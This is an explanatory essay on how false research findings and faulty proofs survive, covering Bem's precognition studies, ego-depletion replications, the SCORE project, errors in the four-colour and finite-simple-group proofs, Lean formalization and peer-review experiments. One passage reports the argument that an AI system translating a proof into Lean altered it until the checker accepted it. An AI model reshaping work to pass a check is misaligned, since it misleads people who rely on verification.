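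Ioannidis wrote that "it can be proven that most claimed research findings are false". The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on numbers that nobody had measured, especially the share of tested hypotheses that are true and the amount of bias. By his estimates, a positive result from a good randomized trial is true about 85% of the time, while one from an exploratory study of disease in a population is true at most about 20% of the time. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that there were more false claims than many people suspected, but called the proof partly circular because the model allowed no study to provide strong evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that even without bias, most findings from research that is neither randomized nor large are probably false, though this still depends on his guesses about how many of the hypotheses are true.

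*Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) pointed out that repeating studies considerably improves the odds that a positive result is true. If the imaginary field retests its 95 positive results with the same power and threshold, about 25 true results and two false ones will pass. More than 90% of the results that pass both tests are true, although the second test misses half of the true results among the original 95.

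### Bem's evidence for precognition

In 2011 a leading journal of social psychology published evidence that people can sense the future. *Feeling the Future*, by Daryl Bem, a well-known psychologist at Cornell University, reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Eight of the experiments gave significant results, and the average effect was 0.22 standard deviations.

In the first experiment, 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess. Students found the erotic pictures 53.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%, but did no better than chance with other pictures. The last two experiments reversed an ordinary memory test. Students saw 48 words and typed all they could remember. The computer then picked 24 of the words at random for them to practise. Students had remembered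 slightly more of the words they later practised than of the others.

Bem deliberately used familiar procedures and simple statistics, and he offered his software to anyone who wanted to repeat his experiments. His paper looked like other papers in the field, so psychologists who did not believe it had to ask whether the usual methods were good enough.

The paper shows some of the freedom Bem had in designing and analyzing his experiments. He said he had set a minimum of 100 participants per experiment, but the last experiment had 50. In the first experiment, 40 sessions included negative and neutral pictures, while the other 60 used positive pictures. He also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the *p*-value. Bem mentioned a small experiment that had found nothing, and he reported several alternative analyses to reassure readers that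 he had not picked the most favorable one. None of this proves that he searched for significant results, but readers could not tell how many other options he had considered.

An innocent choice in scoring the memory test affected one of Bem's results. He wanted to give more weight to students who remembered more words, so he took the number of practised words a student remembered minus the number of unpractised words, and multiplied this difference by the total remembered. A student who remembered 10 practised and 8 unpractised words scored 2 × 18 = 36, while one who remembered 6 and 4 scored 2 × 10 = 20. Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting the Past*, recalculated his results using the simple difference. One of the two memory experiments was still significant, but the other was not (*p* = 0.071).

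Replications of Bem's memory test mostly failed. In *Failing the Future* (2012), Ritchie, Wiseman and French reported three preregistered attempts, which tested 150 people in total and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem rejected their paper under its policy of not publishing replications. Later that year, it did publish a paper by Galak and colleagues, who had run seven experiments with 3,289 people and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. One of the seven results was significant, but seven tests of a nonexistent effect have a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive.

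Galak and colleagues also checked that their method could detect an effect of practice. They had 69 people practise the words before the memory test rather than after it, and 68 of them remembered more practised than unpractised words. Combining all 19 experiments on the memory test, including Bem's, they found an average effect of 0.04, not significantly different from zero. The only factor that made a clear difference was whether Bem had run the experiment, with an average effect of 0.29 in his two experiments and 0.02 in the other 17.

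Bem had warned that an experimenter's attitude might affect the results, and cited joint experiments in which a believer sometimes succeeded where a sceptic failed. But when Galak and colleagues left out Bem's own experiments, other researchers who expected an effect did not find one. *Feeling the future*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, also lists a failed attempt in 2021 by Marilyn Schlitz, the believer in those joint experiments.

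The supporters' main reply was a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, by Bem and three colleagues. It had the same main title as the original paper, *Feeling the Future*, and covered 90 experiments from 33 laboratories. The average effect was 0.09, and it was far too consistent to be due to chance. Bem and his colleagues argued that the memory test was a poor choice for replication because it was slow, while Bem's other tasks gave people no time to reflect. The average effect was 0.11 for the fast tasks and only 0.03 for the slow ones.

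This explanation conflicts with what Bem wrote in 2011. He expected the memory test, which had given the largest effect of his nine experiments, to be among the easiest to replicate. The meta-analysis also can't rule out bias in the studies it combines, although most of its several tests for bias detected none. Ioannidis had noted that in a field with nothing to discover, the average published effect measures only the bias of the research.

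In 2023, the Transparent Psi Project provided a better test of the fast tasks, using methods that supporters and sceptics had agreed on in advance. Ten laboratories repeated Bem's first experiment with more than 2,000 people, who found the erotic pictures 49.89% of the time. Some parapsychologists still dispute the criticisms of Bem's work, but this result is very hard to reconcile with the 53.1% he reported.

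Simmons and colleagues think psychologists were more willing to listen to their warning because of Bem's paper and the exposure of Stapel's fraud the same year. Most psychologists had never believed in precognition, so they could reject Bem's result and blame his methods, but many of them had used the same methods to support ideas they did believe.

### Ego depletion

One such idea was that willpower runs down with use. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and three colleagues described an experiment in which hungry students sat in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Some could eat the sweets, while others had to eat radishes. The students then worked on a puzzle without knowing it was unsolvable. Those who had eaten radishes gave up after about 8 minutes, and those who had eaten chocolate after about 19. The researchers concluded that resisting temptation had used up a limited resource,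 and called the effect *ego depletion*.

Ego depletion became one of the best-known ideas in social psychology. Researchers tested it with many kinds of task, and Baumeister coauthored a bestselling book about willpower. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 published tests and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Evan Carter and Michael McCullough then argued that the published tests included suspiciously few failures. After they corrected for this, the estimated effect was much smaller and possibly zero. Other researchers doubted the correction because methods for estimating how many studies are missing can be unreliable.

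Hagger and his colleagues next organized a test in which 23 laboratories followed one preregistered plan. More than 2,100 people watched words appear on a screen. One group pressed a key for every word with an "e" in it, while the other had to hold back if the "e" was close to another vowel. Both groups then did a second task that required self-control. In 2016 the team reported an average effect of 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero and ruled out anything much above 0.15.

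Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs objected to the task. In the older version, people got into the habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to break it. The computer version skipped the first stage, so Baumeister and Vohs thought participants had little to resist. Baumeister said he had suggested other tasks, which the organizers turned down. The objection was reasonable, although participants did say the harder version of the computer task took more effort.

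Vohs then led a larger study to answer it. Experts in the field helped choose two procedures, and 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people. The planned analysis, published in 2021, found a nonsignificant effect of 0.06. When the team included the participants its rules had excluded, the effect was 0.08 and just significant. Another project that year, with 12 laboratories and a different task, found a significant effect of 0.10.

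These results do not rule out a small effect, but the earlier experiments could not have established one. A researcher needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10, and the classic experiments had a few dozen in total. If the effect is that small, most of their positive results must have been due in large part to chance, selective analysis or the failure to publish negative results.

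Baumeister still defends ego depletion. He and his colleagues point to hundreds of positive studies from many laboratories, and argue that a few minutes of a mild computer task may not tire people enough to produce the effect. They also now say that people conserve energy when it runs low, rather than running out. The number of positive studies is weak evidence if nobody knows how many negative ones went unpublished. The point about mild tasks is stronger, because hours of hard mental work may well affect people in ways that these replications did not test. The basic idea is also plausible, unlike precognition, since everyone has been tired. But the replications are strong evidence against the large effect from brief tasks that textbooks described.

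### The psychology and cancer biology projects

Single cases like these can't show how common the problem is, since people tend to replicate findings that they already doubt. Brian Nosek and about 270 colleagues therefore repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. They reported in 2015 that 97% of the original studies had found significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect in the replications was about half as large as in the originals. The New York Times (2026) gives the success rate as 39%, which is the share of findings that the replicators judged to have held up.

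Daniel Gilbert of Harvard and three colleagues argued that many of the replications had differed too much from the originals. For example, a study about race and university admissions had used students at Stanford, but the replicators ran it in Amsterdam. Nosek's group later tested this objection on ten of the studies whose original authors had criticized the replication plans. Other experts reviewed and improved the plans, and several laboratories carried them out. The typical correlation was 0.05, about the same as with the earlier plans and far below the 0.37 of the original studies. Differences in method may still explain particular failures, but not most of the failures retested.

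Nosek also worked with cancer biologists on a similar project, which ended in 2021. They planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. None of the papers described its methods fully enough for the team to design a replication without asking the authors, and about a third of the authors did not help. Fewer than half of the effects met most of the team's criteria for replication, and the typical effect was 85% smaller than the original. These were experiments on cells and animals, so replication problems extend beyond studies that use questionnaires and student volunteers.

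### The SCORE results of 2026

SCORE, the largest replication project so far, published its results in April 2026. It involved 865 researchers, and the US Defense Department's research agency paid for it to learn whether people or software could forecast which findings would hold up. Tyner and colleagues report the replications, which covered 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 social and behavioural science journals.

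To test each claim fairly, the teams used the original materials where they could and registered their plans in advance. Other researchers reviewed each plan first, including an original author if one was willing. The typical replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect of the original size. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original authors had not used, such as a different survey.

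By the most common measure, a replication succeeds if its result is significant and has the same pattern as the original. On this measure, 49.3% of the papers replicated, with an uncertainty range of 43.8% to 54.7%. The rate for individual claims was higher, at 55.1%, because some papers contributed several claims. About 40% of papers showed no significant effect, and nearly 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. If an effect did not exist, chance would produce a significant result in the opposite direction in about 2.5% of tests. Some of the reversals may therefore reflect real differences between populations or biases in one of the datasets.

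The effects were also smaller, with a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one variable that is associated with variation in the other, so the typical share fell from about 6% to about 1%. An effect that small can be real but not useful.

| Field | Papers tested | Replicated | Original correlation | Replication correlation |
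|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The differences between fields were no larger than chance could explain, and education's high rate is based on only 13 papers. Psychology did about as well as the other fields, although its failed replications have had the most publicity.

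Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other measures of success, and the rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A hypothetical example shows why they differ so much. Suppose a study of 200 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 500 people finds 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.11. The replication is not significant, so it fails by the usual measure. But combining the two studies gives a correlation of about 0.09, which is significant, so a measure that pools the evidence counts the replication as a success. Pooling gave SCORE's highest rate, 74.8%, but it is generous because every original study reported a positive result, and any bias in the original remains in the combined estimate.

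Now suppose the replication has 800 people and finds a correlation of 0.10, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.17. The usual measure counts this as a success because the result is significant. A stricter measure counts it as a failure because the original correlation of 0.25 falls outside the replication's margin of error. The stricter measure gave the lowest replication rate, 28.6%. The usual measure suits someone who wants to know whether an effect exists at all, but an official planning a programme, who needs to know the size of the effect, has reason to look at the stricter one.

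### Why a failed replication does not prove the original false

How much a failed replication matters depends on its power. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being true. A failed replication lowers that chance only to about 34% if the replication had 50% power, but to 5% if it had 95% power.

SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% if each effect was as large as the original study reported. Original studies tend to exaggerate effects, so the real power was often lower. For an effect three-quarters of the original size, the median power was 94.5% in replications with new data and 83.7% in those with existing data. Many true effects may be smaller still. A failed replication is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the published one but much weaker evidence against a small one.

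A replication may also test a slightly different claim from the original. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama in its experiment. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or, in another country, the national leader. The right choice depends on why Obama mattered in the original, which the original researchers may not have known. They can fairly argue that the new version tested something else, but a finding that holds only for one president at one time is much less general than most papers claim. The defence is more convincing when someone states the necessary conditions beforehand and then shows that the effect appears under them.

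Replicators make mistakes too, and even a successful replication can be misleading. If both studies use the same faulty questionnaire, their results may match even though both studies are wrong about what it measures.

SCORE's replication rate of 49.3% does not show what share of the findings are true. Replications would succeed about half the time if half of the findings were true and replications detected every true effect, but also if 70% were true and replications had a 70% chance of detecting each true effect. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires further assumptions about how large the true effects are.

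### How the choice of papers affects the estimate

SCORE chose its papers more carefully than earlier projects, but the final sample was not random. The organizers drew 3,900 papers, representative of the journals and years, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Teams then took on the papers they had the skills, time and money to repeat. They started work on 198 and finished 164, about one in nine of those eligible. Psychology made up about 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of the finished ones, while the shares for education and political science fell.

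Nobody knows in which direction this biased the result. Cheap, quick experiments are easier to repeat and may be less reliable than studies that took years, but an expensive study may rest on a single dataset that nobody has checked. The cancer biology project had the same problem to a greater degree, since it completed only about a quarter of its planned experiments.

The organizers also selected only positive results, which makes some decline inevitable. Among studies of equally large effects, those that happen to overestimate the effect are more likely to reach significance and enter the sample. Replications of these studies therefore find smaller effects on average, even if every original author was scrupulous. Tyner and colleagues' selection of positive results can explain only part of the decline, because about 90% of the results in the papers they examined were significant anyway.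 Journals and authors had probably done most of the filtering before SCORE began.

The sample came from fairly prominent journals and excluded qualitative research and claims of no effect. Its papers are now at least eight years old. Many journals have since begun to require data and code, and more researchers register their plans before collecting data. Newer papers may therefore replicate more often, though SCORE found no significant change in the success rate between 2009 and 2018.

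## Accepted mathematical proofs that turned out to be wrong

Mathematicians have accepted wrong proofs for years, and in one case for four decades, even though any error in a complete proof is visible. People who write wrong proofs usually believe them.

### Kempe's colour swaps

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England when he noticed that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. He asked whether this was true of every map. (Countries that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours.) In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, published a proof that it was in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. According to the University of St Andrews' *The four colour theorem*, the mathematician William Story read the paper before publication and simplified parts of it. The proof contained a mistake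 that neither he nor anyone else noticed for eleven years.

In *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, Sipka explains the argument in modern terms. If four colours are enough for every map with *n* countries, then they are enough for a map with *n* + 1 countries once one country, X, is removed. If there is always some way to put X back and give it one of the four colours, then four colours are enough for maps of every size.

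Kempe first showed that X can be a country with at most five neighbours. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, gives a formula that proves this for maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner. Cayley had shown that these are the only maps anyone needs to consider. If *C*ₖ is the number of countries with *k* sides, then

4*C*₂ + 3*C*₃ + 2*C*₄ + *C*₅ − *C*₇ − 2*C*₈ − 3*C*₉ − … = 12

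Only countries with five or fewer sides add to the total, so a map without any could never reach 12.

If the neighbours of country X use three colours or fewer, X can take an unused colour. If they use all four, Kempe's method changes some of the neighbours' colours by swapping two colours within a region. A red-green region, for example, is a connected group of countries that are all red or green. Swapping red and green throughout the region leaves the map properly coloured, because no country bordering it is red or green.

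The proof is correct when X has four neighbours. Suppose that, in order around X, they are A (red), B (blue), C (green) and D (yellow). If A and C are in different red-green regions, swapping the colours in A's region turns A green, and X can be red. If they are in the same region, it forms a ring with X that separates B from D. Swapping the colours in B's blue-yellow region then turns B yellow without affecting D, and X can be blue.

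With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. Let them be A (red), B (blue), C (yellow), D (green) and E (blue). If no red-yellow chain joins A to C, or no red-green chain joins A to D, one swap is again enough. In the remaining case both chains exist, and Kempe made two swaps:

1. The red-yellow chain from A to C cuts B off from D. Swapping blue and green in B's region therefore turns B green and leaves D green.
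2. The red-green chain from A to D cuts E off from C. Swapping blue and yellow in E's region therefore turns E yellow and leaves C yellow.
3. None of the five neighbours is now blue, so X can be blue.

Either swap works on its own, but in 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which each swap "prevents the other from being of any avail". The two chains both contain red countries and can cross at one of them, which allows B's blue-green region to touch E's blue-yellow region. Suppose a green country in B's region borders a yellow country in E's region. The first swap turns the green country blue and the second turns the yellow one blue, so two neighbouring countries now have the same colour. Making the swaps one after the other does not help, because the first can break the chain that made the second safe.

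Sipka suggests two reasons why nobody saw this earlier. Kempe wrote almost entirely in prose, which made his steps hard to verify, and his 16 diagrams mostly illustrated definitions. None showed the method applied to a complicated map. The method also succeeds on many maps, including one that Sipka uses to illustrate the five-neighbour case, so a reader who tried a few examples might well have been reassured.

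Kempe could not repair the proof, but much of it remained useful. Heawood used the same swaps to prove that five colours are always enough. With five colours, X has no colour available only if its five neighbours all have different colours. A single swap then frees a colour for X, as it does with four neighbours and four colours.

Kempe's general plan survived too. He had listed a few arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in every map, and had tried to show that a colouring of the rest of the map could always be extended to include the arrangement. This failed only for the country with five neighbours. Later mathematicians replaced that country with larger clusters of countries. In 1904 Paul Wernicke showed that a map whose countries all have at least five sides must contain either two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. The clusters soon became too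 complicated to check by hand, since a ring of 14 countries around a cluster has 199,291 essentially different colourings. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the proof in 1976 with a long computer calculation, and later wrote that Kempe's paper contained most of the basic ideas.

### Voevodsky's errors

Unlike Kempe, a part-time mathematician writing about a puzzle, Vladimir Voevodsky worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and had won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In a talk there titled *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) described several errors in his area, including two of his own.

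In 1986, Spencer Bloch published a groundbreaking paper on motivic cohomology, a highly abstract part of geometry. Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma, which left almost all of the paper's claims unproved. A new proof, which replaced one paragraph with 30 pages, did not become public until 1993, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it.

Voevodsky and two colleagues found a way around Bloch's lemma that relied on a paper Voevodsky had written in 1992–93. Several groups studied this paper in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999–2000 he lectured on it while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was wrong as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated version that was enough for all the applications, and published the correction in 2006.

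"This story got me scared," Voevodsky said in his lecture. He did not think it was an accident that so many readers had missed the error. He said that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check, and resembles arguments known to be correct. Kempe's argument for the five-neighbour case also closely resembled the correct argument for four neighbours.

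In 1989 Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a false theorem about higher-dimensional algebraic structures. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a preprint with an argument implying that their main result could not be true. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until autumn 2013.

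He blamed this partly on the form of Simpson's argument. Simpson had a counterexample but could not point to the faulty step, so the mistake might have been in either paper. Reputation also mattered, because both authors were well known by 1998. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody came forward to challenge them. A newcomer reading the 1989 paper would not have known that specialists were avoiding it.

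The seminars are strong evidence that many capable people can study a proof without finding its error. Although Voevodsky was arguing for computer-checked proofs, he had little reason to exaggerate his own mistakes. Still, a few errors cannot show how often trusted papers go unchecked.

The case also shows why relying on a result is a weaker test of it in mathematics than in a laboratory. A physicist who builds on a false measurement will probably get an experiment that does not work. A mathematician who uses a lemma normally uses only its statement and does not repeat its proof, so if the statement is true, or close enough for the purpose, errors in the proof do not affect the later work.

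### False theorems and faulty proofs

An error in a proof leaves the theorem unproved, but the theorem may still be true. Kempe's method fails on Heawood's map, but four colours are still enough to colour it. Bloch's lemma was true but needed a much longer proof. Simpson's counterexample, however, showed that the theorem it addressed was false.

When a proof turns out to be wrong, sometimes nobody knows whether the result itself is false. Mark Spivakovsky announced a proof of a famous conjecture on the resolution of singularities, a way of smoothing out the sharp points of geometric shapes. Mathematicians believed the proof for several years before someone found a mistake, and the conjecture was still open when Voevodsky gave his talk.

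If a theorem is true despite its flawed proof, later work that depends on it is safe once someone supplies a correct proof. If the theorem is false, everyone who used it has to check whether their own results still hold.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians faced this risk on a much larger scale with the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups cannot be broken down into smaller groups, and every finite group is built from them, much as whole numbers are built from primes. According to the classification, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, known as sporadic groups.

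The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in some 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians, according to an estimate quoted in Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics*. Daniel Gorenstein divided the problem into cases in 1972, assigned many of them and kept track of progress. Around 1980 the specialists agreed that they had finished, and *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018) dates the announcement to 1983.

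One case in the classification of finite simple groups, that of "quasithin" groups, was left unfinished. The mathematician who had announced a solution circulated a long manuscript section by section but never published it, and years passed before specialists realized that it was incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually solved the case and found no new groups. Their proof was published in 2004 in two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages.

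Mathematicians worried that the classification of finite simple groups had missed a group. *The Classification*, by the mathematician Mark Ronan, quotes the fear that somebody who did not really expect a certain group to exist might have "disproved" it by mistake. The theorem would then have been false. In a 2004 article excerpted in University of St Andrews' *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that researchers had been using the classification since about 1980 and had solved virtually all the major open problems in finite group theory, but the proof had a gap for most of that time.

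The specialists knew that the proof was in poor condition. Solomon recalls in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* that some of its articles cited others that had never appeared. In the early 1980s he, Gorenstein and Richard Lyons began rewriting the whole proof in one series of books. By 2018 they had published seven of a planned twelve volumes. Aschbacher reported that people had found other gaps over the years and closed most of them quickly.

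### What Axiom found

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the entire proof in Lean, a proof checker. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. They followed the original proof, so they had to deal with every mistake in the parts they used.

Most of the mistakes were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and conditions an author forgot to state. Axiom counted 34 departures from the published record that were more important, about one for every 440 pages of the original. Самойлова (2026) reports in a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, that some published claims had counterexamples and that the team had to develop new arguments.

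The most serious problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key component of the classification. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains the terms:

- An *involution* is a member *t* of a group *G* that is not the identity (the transformation that changes nothing) but gives the identity when performed twice.
- The *centralizer* of *t*, written *C*(*t*), contains every member of *G* that commutes with *t*, meaning that the order in which one performs the two makes no difference.
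- *O*(*G*) is the largest normal subgroup of *G* with an odd number of members. (Normal subgroups are the smaller groups inside *G* that can be used to break it down.)

*G* is *unbalanced* if it has an involution *t* for which *O*(*C*(*t*)) is not contained in *O*(*G*).

The 120 ways of rearranging five cards are an example of an unbalanced group. Let *t* swap the first two cards. Twelve rearrangements commute with *t*, because they can swap the first two cards or leave them alone, and put the last three in any order. The largest normal subgroup of odd size within these twelve is the three rotations of the last three cards. These rotations make the full group unbalanced, because its only normal subgroup of odd size contains just the identity.

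The theorem classifies all such groups. Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof depended, and proved the theorem another way. As with Kempe's proof, the counterexamples disproved a step but not the conclusion. But this error had gone unnoticed for 40 years in a heavily used proof, and Aschbacher and Smith's volumes had not completed that proof after all.

The classification is true, and none of the errors changed the list of groups. The specialists were right to believe the theorem but too confident in the published proof. Decades of use without a contradiction were decent evidence for the list, but little evidence that each of the 500 articles was sound.

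### What a proof checker guarantees

In a formal proof, every step follows from the axioms of mathematics by fixed rules of logic, and a computer can check each one. The result of the check doesn't depend on the author's reputation or on how much the argument resembles a correct one. Such proofs used to be extremely laborious to write. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems can now write formal proofs in days.

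Somebody still has to run the check properly. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry" in place of a proof, or can add an extra axiom, so a careful user looks for both. The checker could also contain a bug, and Lean has had at least one that affected its logic. A proof's size can also make it hard to check. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

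When a proof assistant such as Lean successfully checks a proof, it establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* if *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement, but its checker would reject any attempted proof of it.

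A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone remembers to exclude zero but accidentally adds the condition that *c* is smaller than *a*. Then *cⁿ* is smaller than *aⁿ*, so *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* can't equal *cⁿ*. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, but that proof wouldn't establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

Anyone who knows Lean can compare a two-line statement with the original. Some parts of the classification are nearly as easy to check. *FormaTheoria* (2026), an earlier project to formalize parts of it, states the theorem that every finite group of odd order is "solvable" using only expert-checked definitions from Lean's standard library. The full classification needs far more definitions. According to Xena, the definitions behind Axiom's statement, including those of the sporadic groups, take up about 5,600 lines of code. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not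 met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the statement would be false and a proof should be impossible. But the proof does not rule out a definition that is too broad, because letting in groups that do not belong would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

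A written proof can be unsound even when its theorem has been correctly stated and proved in a formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until the checker accepts it. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that the Lean version does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though people can still check a particular translation. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it, as mathematicians did with Kempe's.

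The formal code may also prove less than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

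## How well reviewers and forecasters spot false results

Exposed frauds and failed proofs cannot show how often reviewers miss errors. To measure this, some researchers have planted errors in a paper and counted how many the reviewers found, or sent the same paper to different reviewers with one detail changed. Others have asked people to predict the results of replications not yet carried out.

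### Planted errors

*Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (William Baxt and colleagues, 1998) tested reviewers with a paper on an invented trial of the drug propranolol for migraine, written to contain ten major errors and 13 minor ones. All the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* were sent the paper, and 203 returned a report. On average, they found about a third of the major errors. The 117 who recommended rejection found 39% of them, the 67 who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. About two-thirds of the 203 did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

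In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) reported a similar test at a general medical journal. They took a real paper that the journal had accepted and, with its authors' permission, added eight weaknesses. Of 420 reviewers, 221 replied, commenting on an average of two weaknesses each. According to an earlier summary in Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), nobody found more than five. One group did not know it was taking part in an experiment and did about as well as the others, which makes it less likely that reviewers did badly only because they knew the task was artificial.

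The largest test, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), also examined whether training improved reviews. Schroter, Black and colleagues recruited about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomized trials. Everyone reviewed the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received materials to study at home, and a third had no training. The reviewers were due to receive the second paper two or three months later and the third about six months after that.

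*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) found that before training, reviewers caught an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. They most often caught biased randomization, meaning that the way patients were assigned to treatments could have favoured one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

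On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors, those who attended the workshop found 2.96, and those who studied at home found 3.14. Training helped reviewers find about one more of the nine major errors. By the third paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' first scores. Most reviewers who attended the workshop had expected it to improve their reviews.

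Other attempts to train reviewers have done no better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no overall effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied between trials and the margin of error was wide. Choosing better reviewers is also hard. One analysis in the Peer Review Congress abstracts found that younger reviewers and those trained in statistics or epidemiology wrote better reports. But *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) examined 2,856 reviews at another journal and found that neither formal training in statistics nor academic rank predicted quality. Both studies measured quality by editors' ratings rather than by counting the errors reviewers found.

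Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If each reviewer independently has a 29% chance of finding a particular error, the chance that at least one finds it is 50% with two reviewers and 64% with three. The true figures are probably lower, because some errors are hard for every reviewer to find.

All three experiments tested reviewers on visible flaws, so they don't measure how well reviewers detect invented data. All three were in medicine, and the *BMJ* reviewers read papers outside their own specialities. On the other hand, about half of the eligible *BMJ* reviewers declined to take part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed, so the volunteers may have been better than the average reviewer.

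### Welcome and unwelcome results

Reviewers look harder for errors when they dislike a result. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal versions of a paper on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it. All the versions described the same procedure, but some reported that rewards did not reduce interest, as behaviourists generally expected, and others reported that they did. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods 4.2 on average when they liked the result and 2.4 when they did not.

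Mahoney had also accidentally left an inconsistency in the manuscript. About 71% of the reviewers who received the unwelcome result noticed it, compared with 25% of those who received the welcome one. Each group had only about 15 people, so these percentages are rough.

Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues (2010) found the same pattern in a larger experiment, reported in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*. They wrote two versions of a paper about a made-up trial comparing two antibiotic treatments in orthopaedic surgery. In the positive version, one treatment worked better, and in the no-difference version, both worked equally well. Two orthopaedic journals sent the versions out for review, and 210 reviewers replied. Of those who read the positive version, 97% recommended publication, compared with 80% of those who read the no-difference version. Reviewers of the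 positive version also gave its methods section a higher score, although the methods sections were identical.

Both versions of the paper contained five deliberate errors. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version that reported no difference and 0.41 in the positive version. Checking the positive version less carefully cannot be justified, even though a journal might have good reasons to prefer a treatment that works, since doctors can use it.

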